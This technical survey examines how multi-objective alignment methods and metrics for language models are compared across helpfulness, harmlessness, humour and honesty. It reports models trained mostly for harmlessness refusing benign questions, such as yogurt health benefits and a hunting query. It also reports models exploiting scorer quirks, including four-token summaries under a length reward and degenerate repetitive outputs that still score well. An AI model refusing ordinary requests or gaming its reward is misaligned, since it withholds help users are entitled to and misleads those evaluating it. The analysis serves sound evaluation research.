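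If the response pairs come from different prompts, the correlation partly reflects differences between the prompts, because some prompts lead to lower harmlessness scores for any response. The policy cannot choose its prompts, so an aggregation method can act only on trade-offs between responses to the same prompt.

Correlations on ordinary responses can also understate the conflict that appears later in training. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second objective to the Reddit data by labelling the shorter summary in each pair as the winner. The quality and conciseness labels disagree on 60% of the 92,858 pairs, so they still agree on about 40%, which is not far below chance. The conflict is severe at the extremes, because an empty summary would beat every other on conciseness. In Lu and Jiang's experiment, a length reward pushed a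 model to write summaries of four tokens.

### Red-team prompts and the choice to refuse

On a red-team prompt, the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness becomes a choice between answering and refusing. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a US senator's home address. A response that supplies an address scores 9.63 on helpfulness and −30.25 on harmlessness, and a refusal scores −0.46 and 15.13. Answering gains 10.09 points of helpfulness and loses 45.38 points of harmlessness, so a weighted sum ranks answering higher only if the weight on helpfulness is above 45.38 ÷ (10.09 + 45.38), or about 0.82. On a grid of 11 weights, nine users get the refusal and two get an address.

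The 0.82 threshold for privacy comes from the harmlessness scorer's wider range of numbers on this prompt, not from a deliberate choice. If the designer rescaled the two gaps to the same size, the switch would happen at 0.5. The Tchebycheff method is also sensitive to scale because it measures shortfalls in the scorers' units. A designer who leaves the scales alone therefore weights the objectives, in effect, before the user does.

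A good enough response can remove most of the conflict. The same paper describes a user who wants to make a phishing website more sophisticated. One response, which declines and offers guidance on collecting data legitimately, scores 11.81 on helpfulness and 12.31 on harmlessness. Compared with a bare refusal, it gains far more helpfulness than it loses in harmlessness, so it is the better choice unless the weight on harmlessness is very high. The width of the front on such prompts therefore depends on whether the base model can write responses like this.

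Part of the measured disagreement between scorers is noise. The paper also lists pairs in which both responses are refusals with the same ending, yet the helpfulness scorer prefers one and the harmlessness scorer the other. It calls these conflicts uninformative because the responses differ only in phrasing. An agreement rate like the 26% above still counts them as disagreements.

### How the safety datasets differ

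HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2022, consists of two collections of conversations. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for help with everyday tasks and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, which counted as the losing response. Crowdworkers therefore judged each pair on either helpfulness or harmlessness, but not both.

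PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails come from a group at Peking University. As Chen and colleagues describe, annotators compare two responses to the same safety-relevant prompt and label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One response can therefore win on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness, so the labels show where the two objectives conflict. The datasets overlap in practice, since Chen and colleagues' BeaverTails experiment takes its pairwise labels from PKU-SafeRLHF.

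HH-RLHF has separate helpful and harmless collections, and many papers score this dataset with two small public reward models, one trained on each. The harmlessness model was trained only on conversations in which someone was trying to cause trouble, where refusing is often the safer response, so it probably had little chance to learn that refusing an innocent question is a mistake. Lee and colleagues found that models trained with most of the weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, while another harmlessness model penalised them.

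The yogurt refusals suggest that some of the conflict in HH-RLHF comes from the scorer rather than the prompts. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest this. They used the same two scorers on both datasets and found rank correlations of −0.652 on HH-RLHF and −0.657 on BeaverTails, although BeaverTails has far more harmful prompts. If the prompts caused most of the conflict, it should have been weaker on HH-RLHF, which is full of everyday questions.

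With other scorers, helpfulness and harmlessness can stop conflicting altogether, even on red-team prompts. Lu and Jiang also run an experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, but they score helpfulness as a response's word count divided by 120, capped at 1. Their harmlessness score is 1 minus the highest probability that a public toxicity classifier assigns to any of its labels. They avoid learned preference models because errors in the models' scores would add noise, and they cite evidence that most of the reward gained in helpfulness training comes from longer responses. But a polite refusal of 120 words gets full marks for helpfulness, and politely worded instructions for a burglary would probably do well on both scores. The remaining conflict is between helpfulness and a third objective, conciseness, which favours shorter responses.

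*RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, handles the problem in its labels. Among the strong models it tested, those that did well on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. *RMB* suggests this may be because helpfulness favours detailed answers and harmlessness favours rejection. Its designers made sure that their harmlessness labels did not sacrifice helpfulness. A scorer trained on such labels would presumably score the reply about legitimate data collection above a bare refusal, which would shorten the front.

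Combining both goals in one scorer is less promising. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness, and on both together. The combined models frequently did worse than the specialised ones. Neurons that promoted one behaviour often suppressed the other, although the two goals shared a substantial fraction of neurons.

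A method's lead can vary greatly with the choice of task. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* introduces CAGE, which treats the objectives as parties that each offer the model incentives for its next token. On red-team prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, CAGE had an inner-product score of 0.795, compared with 0.506 for GenARM, which adds the outputs of several steering models. On HH-RLHF prompts with humour as a third objective, the scores were 0.723 and 0.684, and most of CAGE's smaller gain came from weight settings that traded helpfulness against one other objective. The two tasks also use different base models and scorers, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prompts, but a reader who saw only the red-team result would expect a much larger advantage on HH-RLHF.

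### Honesty and its substitutes

Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty are the standard goals, but most of these benchmarks do not score honesty. The usual third objective on HH-RLHF is humour. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) tests the pairs harmlessness–helpfulness and harmlessness–humour, and Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, use helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A likely reason is that humour is easier to score. A public classifier can score it from the text alone, but scoring honesty would require information about what is true and what the model has grounds to believe.

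Humour is a poor replacement because it introduces a different kind of conflict. The humour classifier favours short, casual replies and the helpfulness scorer favours long, detailed ones, so a method can cover much of the front by varying the length of its replies. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) uses length as an explicit objective, pairing it with humour in one experiment and with harmlessness in another. Success on these pairs is evidence that a method can control style, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a user who wants a confident answer to a question the model cannot answer.

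The faithfulness scorer in the Reddit task comes closer, since it penalises invented details. However, it checks the summary only against the post, so it does not penalise a summary that accurately repeats a false claim.

UltraFeedback is one of the few datasets here that rates honesty directly. It has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts, each response rated from 1 to 5 on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge all four qualities. For the larger model, about 47% of comparisons with the reference answers were ties on honesty, compared with about 3% on instruction following. They attribute the ties to honesty being in effect a yes-or-no quality and to many creative prompts containing no factual claims to check. Net win rates on honesty ranged from 5.1 to 6.3 percentage points across six models, one of which was the starting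 model with no further training.

This is an example of scorers that agree. All the preference pairs come from the same pool of responses, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that objectives such as honesty and truthfulness can be more correlated than conflicting. They expect methods like theirs to gain more where objectives are fundamentally opposed. Their small margins are therefore weak evidence for or against gradient-balancing methods.

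Averaging ratings can also hide changes in honesty. In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Erdogan (2026) averages the same four UltraFeedback ratings into one objective called helpfulness and sets it against verbosity. A model that became more obliging and less honest by the same amount would get the same helpfulness score.

Three related papers score each of the three goals on separate prompts, so no response gets a score on more than one goal. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) tests helpfulness on 805 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, harmlessness on 3,021 unsafe items from BeaverTails, and honesty on part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) and *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew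 Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) use the same three sources. A model that can distinguish the three kinds of prompt could in principle do well on all of them without making any trade-off, so this design suits methods that send different prompts to different specialised components. It provides little information about how a method balances honesty against helpfulness within one response.

*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* describes the honesty metric as the proportion of responses that are both truthful and informative, but the formula multiplies the proportion that are truthful by the proportion that are informative. Suppose a model answers "no comment" to half the questions, which counts as truthful but uninformative, and gives confident falsehoods to the rest, which count as informative but untruthful. No response is both truthful and informative, yet the formula gives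 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 out of 100.

*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* adds a test on HoneSet, a collection of prompts where honesty and helpfulness conflict. Such prompts would show whether aggregation methods differ on honesty, but the standard comparisons in the table don't include them.

| Prompts | Used by | Objectives | Scorers | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Lee and colleagues, Gu and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Two reward models trained on the dataset's two parts, and a humour classifier | No |
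| PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | Lin and colleagues, *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Two reward models from the dataset's makers | No |
| BeaverTails | Lee and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Same as for HH-RLHF | No |
| Reddit posts | Lee and colleagues, Gu and colleagues | Summary quality, faithfulness | Reward model and faithfulness detector | Faithfulness to the post only |
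| UltraFeedback | Vári-Kakas and colleagues | Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness | GPT-4o | Yes |
| Alpaca, BeaverTails and TruthfulQA | *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, each on separate prompts | GPT-4o, and a moderation model for harmlessness | Truthfulness times informativeness |

### Training and testing with the same scorer

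In most of these comparisons, the reward models that guide training also produce the final scores. Lee and colleagues freeze one scorer per objective and use it for every method, in both training and the main evaluation. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* uses the same two reward models to assign the initial rewards and score the final responses. Reusing the scorers treats the methods equally in one sense, but it favours whichever method best fits their quirks.

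A scorer's output depends partly on the quality it is meant to measure and partly on other features it happens to reward. Suppose method A raises the score by 1.0 through quality and 0.4 through other features, while method B raises it by 0.5 and 1.2. On the training scorer, B gains more than A, 1.7 to 1.4. On a new scorer that measures the same quality but has unrelated quirks, A gains more, 1.0 to 0.5. If the new scorer shares the old one's quirks, such as rewarding long answers, B still comes out ahead, and testing on the new scorer fails to show that its lead comes from those quirks.

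The re-scoring experiment by Lee and colleagues is a test of this kind. It covered helpfulness and harmlessness on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. With the new reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning. Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce responses with given target scores, which ties it closely to the scorers that supplied the targets.

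Lee and colleagues show these results only as plotted fronts, so the order is clear but the size of the changes is not. Even with the original scorers, Rewards-in-Context had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails of the five methods in their results table, 6.60 against 10.59 for MAESTRO. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that MAESTRO's lead does not depend on one pair of reward models, and weaker evidence that the original scorers had inflated Rewards-in-Context's results. Since the metric stayed the same and the leading methods all train on weighted sums, the experiment cannot show whether a method that aggregates differently would have done better.

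The HH-RLHF half of the test has a further problem because the yogurt refusals score well on the old harmlessness model and badly on the new one, so the harmlessness-heavy end of every method's front gets worse on both objectives at once. Refusal is not the correct response to every BeaverTails prompt either, and one exception is the hunting question that MAESTRO refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues nevertheless treat BeaverTails as the clean comparison, on the grounds that its prompts are harmful and should be refused.

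Gu and colleagues got a very different result for Rewards-in-Context. In their HH-RLHF experiment it came second of six methods on hypervolume (0.633), behind their own ParetoHqD (0.753) and far ahead of rewarded soups (0.361). They scored the responses with the same kind of public reward models that guide the training. They also counted degenerate responses, which they defined as those that repeat a short phrase more than three times or contain fewer than five words. By this rule, 42% of responses from Rewards-in-Context were degenerate, compared with 31% for rewarded soups, 7% for ParetoHqD and 19% for the untrained base model. The rule is crude, since a list or a song can repeat a phrase for good reason. Even so, scorers that rank a method second when two-fifths of its output may be broken are missing a fault that readers would easily notice.

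A new judge can also confirm a gain without testing how methods rank. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), the mathematics experiment used one family of models both to label the training preferences and to judge how engaging the solutions were. In a separate check on 500 problems, GPT-4o rated 96.8% of the trained model's solutions as engaging, compared with 84.2% of the base model's. This makes it less likely that the improvement was an artefact of the first judge, but the check compared the method only with the base model, not with competing methods.

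Language model judges raise another difficulty, because their instructions can contain an aggregation rule. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare their method's responses on BeaverTails with those of two rival methods. They told the judge to consider both objectives but put harmlessness first, whatever weights the user had chosen, even 0.8 on helpfulness. When the weight on helpfulness was 0.2, their method won fewer than half of the comparisons in three of the eight pairings of base model and rival. Chen and colleagues expected this, because at such weights their method accepts slightly lower harmlessness scores in return for much higher helpfulness. A judge that gave both objectives equal priority might well have preferred their method's responses.

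## Scoring with a formula that one method already optimises

The judge that put harmlessness first was applying its own aggregation rule. Numerical metrics also apply one when they combine several scores into a single figure, and a method trained on the same rule has an advantage.

For the inner-product score, the head start follows from the definition. With two objectives and a weight of w on the first, the score is the average over the grid of

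w × r₁(w) + (1 − w) × r₂(w)

where r₁(w) and r₂(w) are the model's average scores at that setting. Weighted-sum training with a separate run per setting tries to make each of these terms as large as possible. If every run found its true maximum, no other method could score higher, and a method that returned different models from the same Pareto front could at best tie.

Other metrics have partners of the same kind.

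| Metric | Methods that train on it |
|---|---|
| Inner-product score | Weighted sum, with one run per setting or one model that takes the weights as input |
| Largest weighted shortfall | Tchebycheff methods |
| Share of responses that meet a threshold | Constraint methods with the same threshold |
| Hypervolume | HaM, which trains a set of policies to maximise it |
| Weighted sum at the worst-served weights | MAESTRO, which shifts its training towards those weights |

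HaM is the method in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. Threshold metrics match constraint methods less closely than they appear to, because a constraint method usually controls the average score, while a pass rate is the share of individual responses that meet the threshold.

### Three methods on a quarter circle

Suppose the best attainable averages on two objectives lie on the quarter circle r₁² + r₂² = 1, and a user weights the objectives 0.8 and 0.2. On this curve, the weighted sum is largest where the scores are in the same proportion as the weights, which is at (0.8, 0.2)/√0.68 ≈ (0.970, 0.243).

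The best attainable score on each objective is 1. At the Tchebycheff point, the two weighted shortfalls from 1 are equal, because otherwise the method could reduce the larger one by moving along the circle. So 0.8 × (1 − r₁) = 0.2 × (1 − r₂), which gives r₂ = 4r₁ − 3. Substituting this into the circle's equation gives 17r₁² − 24r₁ + 8 = 0, and the solution with both scores positive is (0.872, 0.489). A third developer ignores the weights, requires at least 0.5 on the second objective and maximises the first, and gets (0.866, 0.500).

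| Method | Scores | Inner product | Largest weighted shortfall | At least 0.5 on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.970, 0.243) | 0.825 | 0.151 | No |
| Tchebycheff | (0.872, 0.489) | 0.796 | 0.102 | No |
| Constraint | (0.866, 0.500) | 0.793 | 0.107 | Yes |

Each method scores best on the metric it optimises, although all three points lie on the Pareto front and none of the training runs went wrong. The threshold is the strictest of the three metrics, since the Tchebycheff point misses it by 0.011 and gets no credit.

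Over the usual grid of 11 settings, exact weighted-sum training would have an inner-product score of 0.830 and exact Tchebycheff training 0.815. The largest shortfall, averaged over the settings, would be 0.122 for the weighted sum and 0.092 for Tchebycheff. The gap in inner product is 1.5% of the range of either score. On a front like this one, a much larger gap between two methods would have to come mainly from something else, such as how well each was trained.

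Papers could also easily report a baseline for the inner-product score. On a symmetric grid, a model that ignores the weights gets the plain average of its two scores. The best such model on the quarter circle is at (0.707, 0.707) and scores 0.707. A method that scores 0.72 would have learned almost nothing about following the weights, but a reader could not tell this from the score alone.

### Zero points, units and percentages

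Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, so the zero on a reward model's scale is arbitrary.

Percentage gains in the inner-product score are meaningless because they change when the same constant is added to every reward score. Lin and colleagues report 2.59 for PARM and 0.80 for GenARM on their safety task, which they describe as a 223.8% increase. Because the weights sum to 1, adding 10 to every reward score raises these figures to 12.59 and 10.80, and the gain falls to 17%. Subtracting 0.7 instead gives 1.89 and 0.10, a gain of 1,790%. The difference is 1.79 in every case, so that is the figure worth reporting, preferably with the spread of scores across responses.

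*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* also overstates a result. It reports that its method, CAGE, improves the inner product by more than 150%, but its table gives 0.795 for CAGE and 0.502 to 0.513 for the three baselines, an increase of 55% to 58%. The larger figure seems to be the ratio, since 0.795 is about 155% of 0.513. Even the corrected percentage depends on the scorers' arbitrary zero points.

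Adding a constant to one objective's scores doesn't change how methods rank. If a scorer's harmlessness outputs all rise by 5, every method's inner-product score rises by 2.5 on the usual grid, which is 5 times the average weight on harmlessness. Multiplying one objective's scores by a constant can change the ranking. In the quarter-circle example, doubling the second objective's scores raises the inner product of the weighted-sum point from 0.825 to 0.873 and that of the Tchebycheff point from 0.796 to 0.893, so the Tchebycheff point now scores higher on the metric that the weighted sum optimises. The same happens with any factor above about 1.6.

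A developer who retrained the weighted-sum model on the doubled scores would regain the lead. The advantage therefore belongs to methods that use the metric's formula with rewards on the metric's scale. MO-ODPO, for example, trains a single model that takes the weights from its prompt, and it rescales each reward to roughly 0 to 1 before weighting it. It therefore maximises a different weighted sum from the one that a raw inner-product score measures, which puts it at a disadvantage even against other weighted-sum methods. Rescaling is a sensible way to stop one scorer from dominating, and an evaluator could apply it to the metric too.

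### Rankings that reverse between metrics

The PKU-SafeRLHF safety results include a clear reversal between hypervolume and inner product. The first two columns of figures in this table come from Lin and colleagues, and the last two come from the UniARM paper, in which Xie and colleagues reran the same methods.

| Method | Hypervolume, first run | Inner product, first run | Hypervolume, re-run | Inner product, re-run |
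|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 1.40 | 68.54 | 1.61 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 |

In the first run, GenARM ranks second of four on hypervolume and last on inner product. In the re-run, it overtakes rewarded soups on inner product but still trails multi-objective decoding, which it beats on hypervolume. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern when the small models steered a 65-billion-parameter model: GenARM scored 114.76 on hypervolume against 96.57 for a variant of multi-objective decoding, but 1.81 against 2.94 on inner product.

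Lin and colleagues attribute GenARM's low inner product to its steering models, which are trained separately and not coordinated, so the responses do not match the stated weights. Their plots also show GenARM's solutions in clusters with gaps between them. The explanation is plausible, but a low inner product can come either from poor models or from good models at the wrong weight settings, and hypervolume cannot detect the second problem.

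An evaluator can easily tell which of the two causes is behind PARM's lead over GenARM by picking, for each weight setting, whichever of GenARM's 11 results has the highest weighted sum. If this raises GenARM's inner-product score a lot, the problem is the mapping from weights to models, which a developer could fix with a lookup table and no further training. If the score hardly changes, the problem is the models themselves.

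The size of the gap also varies between runs. PARM's lead over GenARM fell from 1.79 to 0.97 in the re-run, as GenARM's inner product rose by 0.98 and those of the other three methods rose by about 0.2 each. GenARM's hypervolume barely changed. The first team allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens and the second up to 512, but neither paper establishes that this caused the change in the gap.

Lee and colleagues found a stronger reversal, involving Panacea, when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Panacea is a single model that takes the user's weights through its adapter layers and trains on random weights. The last two columns give each method's weighted sum at the settings where it does worst and best. Each best figure is the worst figure plus the gap the paper reports between them.

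| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served weights | Best-served weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.684 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.072 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.080 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 2.521 |
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 1.871 |

Panacea ranks last on hypervolume and first on inner product. Across the weights, it has both the lowest minimum result and the highest maximum. The inner-product score is an average, so a very good result at one end of the grid can make up for a bad one elsewhere. Panacea's training target has the same property, because it is a weighted sum averaged over random weights.

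However, Panacea beats Bone Soups to first place by only 0.025, and the standard deviations over five training runs are 0.015 and 0.024, so the two are close to a tie. Its last place on hypervolume is much more secure. On the two BeaverTails tasks in the same paper, Panacea has the lowest inner product of all five methods, so training on the metric's formula doesn't guarantee the best score on it.

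Reversals can also occur as a developer tunes one method. CAGE has a setting, τ, that controls how closely it stays to the base model. As τ rose from 0.2 to 0.4, hypervolume fell from 270.68 to 218.78 and inner product rose from 0.772 to 0.781, so a developer would pick 0.2 for hypervolume and 0.4 for inner product. The rise in inner product is small enough to be noise, but the fall in hypervolume is not, so tuning for inner product alone could lower hypervolume considerably.

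### Scoring the worst-served weights

Lee and colleagues added two metrics that suit their method. The minimum scalarised return is a method's lowest weighted sum across weight settings, and the preference gap is the difference between its highest and lowest. MAESTRO has an advantage on the first metric because it trains on weights that an adversary selects where it does badly.

MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups was larger on the minimum scalarised return, which matches what MAESTRO optimises, than on the average inner-product score. This is consistent with the metric favouring MAESTRO. Both metrics are weighted sums in the same units, so the leads can be compared directly. On the harmlessness–helpfulness task with BeaverTails prompts, MAESTRO led by 0.196 on the average inner-product score and 0.353 on the minimum scalarised return. On humour and helpfulness, the leads were 0.273 and 0.419.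 Bone Soups came second on both metrics in both tasks. The matching metric widened MAESTRO's lead, but MAESTRO would have won without it.

On the summary task, MAESTRO came fourth of five at its worst-served weights, ahead of only Panacea. One likely reason is that the metric uses raw scores, whereas the adversary in training uses a smoothed version of each response's rank within its batch on each objective. Using ranks stops a scorer with large numbers from dominating, but the worst-served weights by rank may differ from those by raw score.

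Rankings under the raw version depend on each scorer's arbitrary zero, a weakness the inner-product score does not share. Suppose method X scores 3.5 for a user who cares only about the first objective and 1 for a user who cares only about the second, while method Y scores 2 for each. Y wins on the worst-served user, by 2 to 1. Now add 5 to every score on the second objective, without changing any responses. X scores 3.5 and 6, Y scores 2 and 7, and X wins by 3.5 to 2. The averages favour X by 0.25 both before and after. A ranking by worst-served user therefore needs a common baseline, such as the starting model's score on each objective, before it means much.

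The preference gap has the same problem, and a model can also get a small gap by ignoring the weights. Lee and colleagues note this second problem, so they read the gap together with the other metrics. On the summary task, Rewards-in-Context had the smallest gap but the second-lowest inner product.

### Weighted sums inside the methods

UniARM brings the metric's formula into training more directly. It keeps PARM's target, a weighted sum of prediction losses, and adds a global loss. For this loss, Xie and colleagues score pairs of responses with public reward models, take a weighted sum of each response's scores, and train the model to prefer the response with the higher sum. The evaluation also takes a weighted sum of scores from public reward models, apparently the same ones.

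In Xie and colleagues' ablation experiment, UniARM scored 3.23 on inner product and 123.53 on hypervolume without the global loss, and 3.58 and 129.16 with it. The global loss therefore accounts for about 42% of UniARM's lead over PARM on inner product but only 28% on hypervolume, so most of the lead remains without it. The larger share on inner product is what we would expect if the loss gave UniARM an advantage on the metric it matches. Xie and colleagues describe the term as a regulariser that smooths training, and the gain on hypervolume suggests that it does that as well.

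CAGE is a less obvious case because *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* presents it as an alternative to collapsing the objectives into one number. A theorem in the paper shows that CAGE's policy maximises the weighted sum of the objectives' rewards, minus two penalties that keep it close to the base model. CAGE's lead on inner product is therefore over other weighted-sum methods, and it doesn't show how a different rule would have done.

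A proof can favour one method by construction, just as a benchmark can. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare rewarded soups with their own method, Bone Soups, which trains each starting model on a mixture of the objectives, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other. Assuming that each objective's score falls with the square of the distance from that objective's best parameters, they prove that Bone Soups reaches a higher weighted sum over a wide middle range of weights, from about 0.12 to 0.88 for the 70:30 mixture. They take this as proof that Bone Soups usually has the better Pareto front.

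Under the theorem's assumptions, however, every model on the straight line between the two sets of best parameters is Pareto optimal, since no move brings it closer to both ends. Rewarded soups always produces a model on that line. If the first objective's score falls four times as steeply as the second's, and the user gives the first a weight of 0.8, the rewarded soups model lies 80% of the way from the second objective's best parameters to the first's, and the Bone Soups model lies 97.1% of the way.

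| Method | Shortfall on objective 1 | Shortfall on objective 2 | Weighted total | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.128 |
| Bone Soups | 0.003 | 0.943 | 0.191 | 0.189 |

Lower is better in every column. Bone Soups scores best on the weighted total, as the theorem guarantees. Rewarded soups scores best on the largest weighted shortfall, and its model is exactly the one the Tchebycheff method would choose. Both models are on the same front, so the theorem shows that Bone Soups follows the weighted sum more closely, not that its front is better. Experiments give separate, stronger support for Bone Soups. Lee and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 9.475 for it on harmlessness and helpfulness, against 8.790 for rewarded soups.

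*Merge and Guide* also reports a controllability score, which favours a different family. This is the share of pairs of weight settings in which every objective's score moves in the same direction as its weight. In the door example, the weighted sum returns a refusal at five settings, a full answer at five, and some mixture at equal weights, so 20 of the 55 pairs are ties and fail. Exact weighted-sum training would therefore score 0.64, while the Tchebycheff method, which returns a different policy at each setting, would score 1. On inner product, the weighted sum scores higher, 0.718 to 0.660.

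Controllability is an incomplete measure too, since a method could score 1 with poor responses at every setting, as long as they changed in the right order, so the two kinds of metric are useful together. On the summary task in *Merge and Guide*, Rewards-in-Context had the highest hypervolume of the rival methods but a controllability of only 0.836, so users who wanted its good results could not reliably get them.

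### When the inner product is the right measure

The inner-product score has become a standard metric. PARM, UniARM, CAGE, MAESTRO and *Merge and Guide*, all from 2025 and 2026, report it, as does the 2026 paper *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*. The first five papers propose methods that form weighted sums somewhere in training or decoding, and most of their baselines do too. The score's advantage for weighted-sum methods therefore does little to distort the rankings inside those papers. It would matter to someone who tested a Tchebycheff or constraint method on the same benchmark and found that it scored slightly lower.

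*Merge and Guide* gives the usual argument for the metric, that the weighted sum expresses how much the user cares about each objective. This is a good argument if the weights are exchange rates, so that a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values one point on the first objective as much as four points on the second. For that user, the Tchebycheff point on the quarter circle is worse by 0.029, and the weighted-sum method deserves its lead on the inner product.

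People probably do not mean weights as rates of exchange. MAESTRO prompts the model to "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and tells it that higher weights mean higher priority and that it should prefer the higher-weighted objectives when they conflict. This describes an order of importance rather than a rate of exchange. The scores also have different units. In the humour task, helpfulness is scored by a reward model trained on people's choices, and humour by the raw output of a joke classifier. Few users could say how many points of one they would give up for a point of the other.

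Evaluators could test the inner product by showing pairs of responses with known scores to people with stated weights, recording which they choose, and checking whether a single exchange rate between the objectives predicts the choices along the whole front. If it does, the inner product is the right measure for those people, with the fitted rate in place of the stated weights. *Merge and Guide* includes a check with GPT-4 as judge, but it counts wins on each objective separately, so it doesn't test whether adding the objectives together is right.

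Scoring with a weighted sum is easiest to defend when the outcomes have known monetary values. Suppose a company loses £4 for every complaint that a customer-service model causes and gains £1 for every request it resolves. Weights of 0.8 on avoiding complaints and 0.2 on resolving requests have the same 4:1 ratio, so a method that maximises the weighted sum also maximises profit. This holds only if the scorers estimate how often each outcome occurs, which a reward model trained to rank pairs of responses does not do.

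## Hypervolume: reference point, scale and number of models

Hypervolume is the other standard metric in these comparisons. The evaluator has to choose a reference point and decide how many models each method may submit, and either choice can change which method wins. So hypervolume isn't neutral, even though it uses no user weights and few methods train on its formula.

Hypervolume measures the area covered by rectangles, one per model, each stretching from the reference point to the model's average scores, with overlaps counted once. A model that scores at or below the reference point on any objective adds nothing.

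With two objectives, hypervolume is a sum of vertical strips, one for each non-dominated model. When the models are sorted by increasing first score, each strip's width is the model's gain on the first objective over the previous model, and its height is the model's second score. The invented models from the opening section scored (3, 8), (7, 6) and (9, 2), so their hypervolume from zero is 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 52. The fourth model, at (5, 5), adds nothing because it lies inside the rectangle of (7, 6). Removing (7, 6) would cut the total to 36, while removing (9, 2) would cut it only to 48.

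Suppose a user requires a minimum score on each of two objectives. The pair of minimums lies in the covered area exactly when some model in the set meets both. Hypervolume therefore measures how many such pairs a method can satisfy, treating all pairs above the reference point as equally likely. On this reading, the reference point should be the lowest pair of scores that any user would accept.

Hypervolume is popular mainly because it respects dominance. If for every model in one set, a second set has a model at least as good on all objectives, then each rectangle of the first set lies inside a rectangle of the second. The second set's hypervolume is therefore at least as high, wherever the reference point is. Evaluators also don't need to know the true Pareto front. But the guarantee doesn't cover two sets that are each better in different regions, and the choice of reference point strongly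 affects how those sets compare.

### How the reference point picks the winner

Suppose method A returns one balanced model at (0.6, 0.6), and method B returns two specialised models at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1).

| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| (0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.21 | 1.61 |

For a reference point at (−t, −t), A's hypervolume is (0.6 + t)² and B's is (0.2 + t)(1.8 + t), so B leads by 0.8t. Lowering the point on one objective adds a strip whose length depends on the method's best score on the other objective, which is 1 for B and 0.6 for A. Hypervolume therefore mostly reflects each method's best score on each objective when the reference point is distant, whereas the specialised models add little and the balanced one wins when it is close.

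If randomising is acceptable, B is clearly better than A. Tossing a fair coin between B's two models gives average scores of exactly (0.6, 0.6), so B can do everything A can and more. Hypervolume doesn't reflect this because it is calculated only from the models a method submits.

Ishibuchi's talk *Fair Performance Comparison of Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, which draws on 2018 and 2022 papers with colleagues, shows the same reversal between a near and a distant reference point. It also compares three sets of solutions to a four-objective problem, all on the Pareto front. One set covers only the interior of the front, one only the boundary, and one both. The third is clearly the best spread, but each set has the highest hypervolume for some choice of reference point.

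The effect also applies to comparisons between aggregation methods. Suppose exact weighted-sum and Tchebycheff models are trained at the usual 11 weight settings on the quarter-circle front from the previous section. Both methods return the two ends of the curve, but the Tchebycheff models lie closer together in the middle.

| Reference point | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 3.737 | 3.731 |
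| (0, 0) | 0.737 | 0.731 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.246 | 0.263 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.011 | 0.017 |

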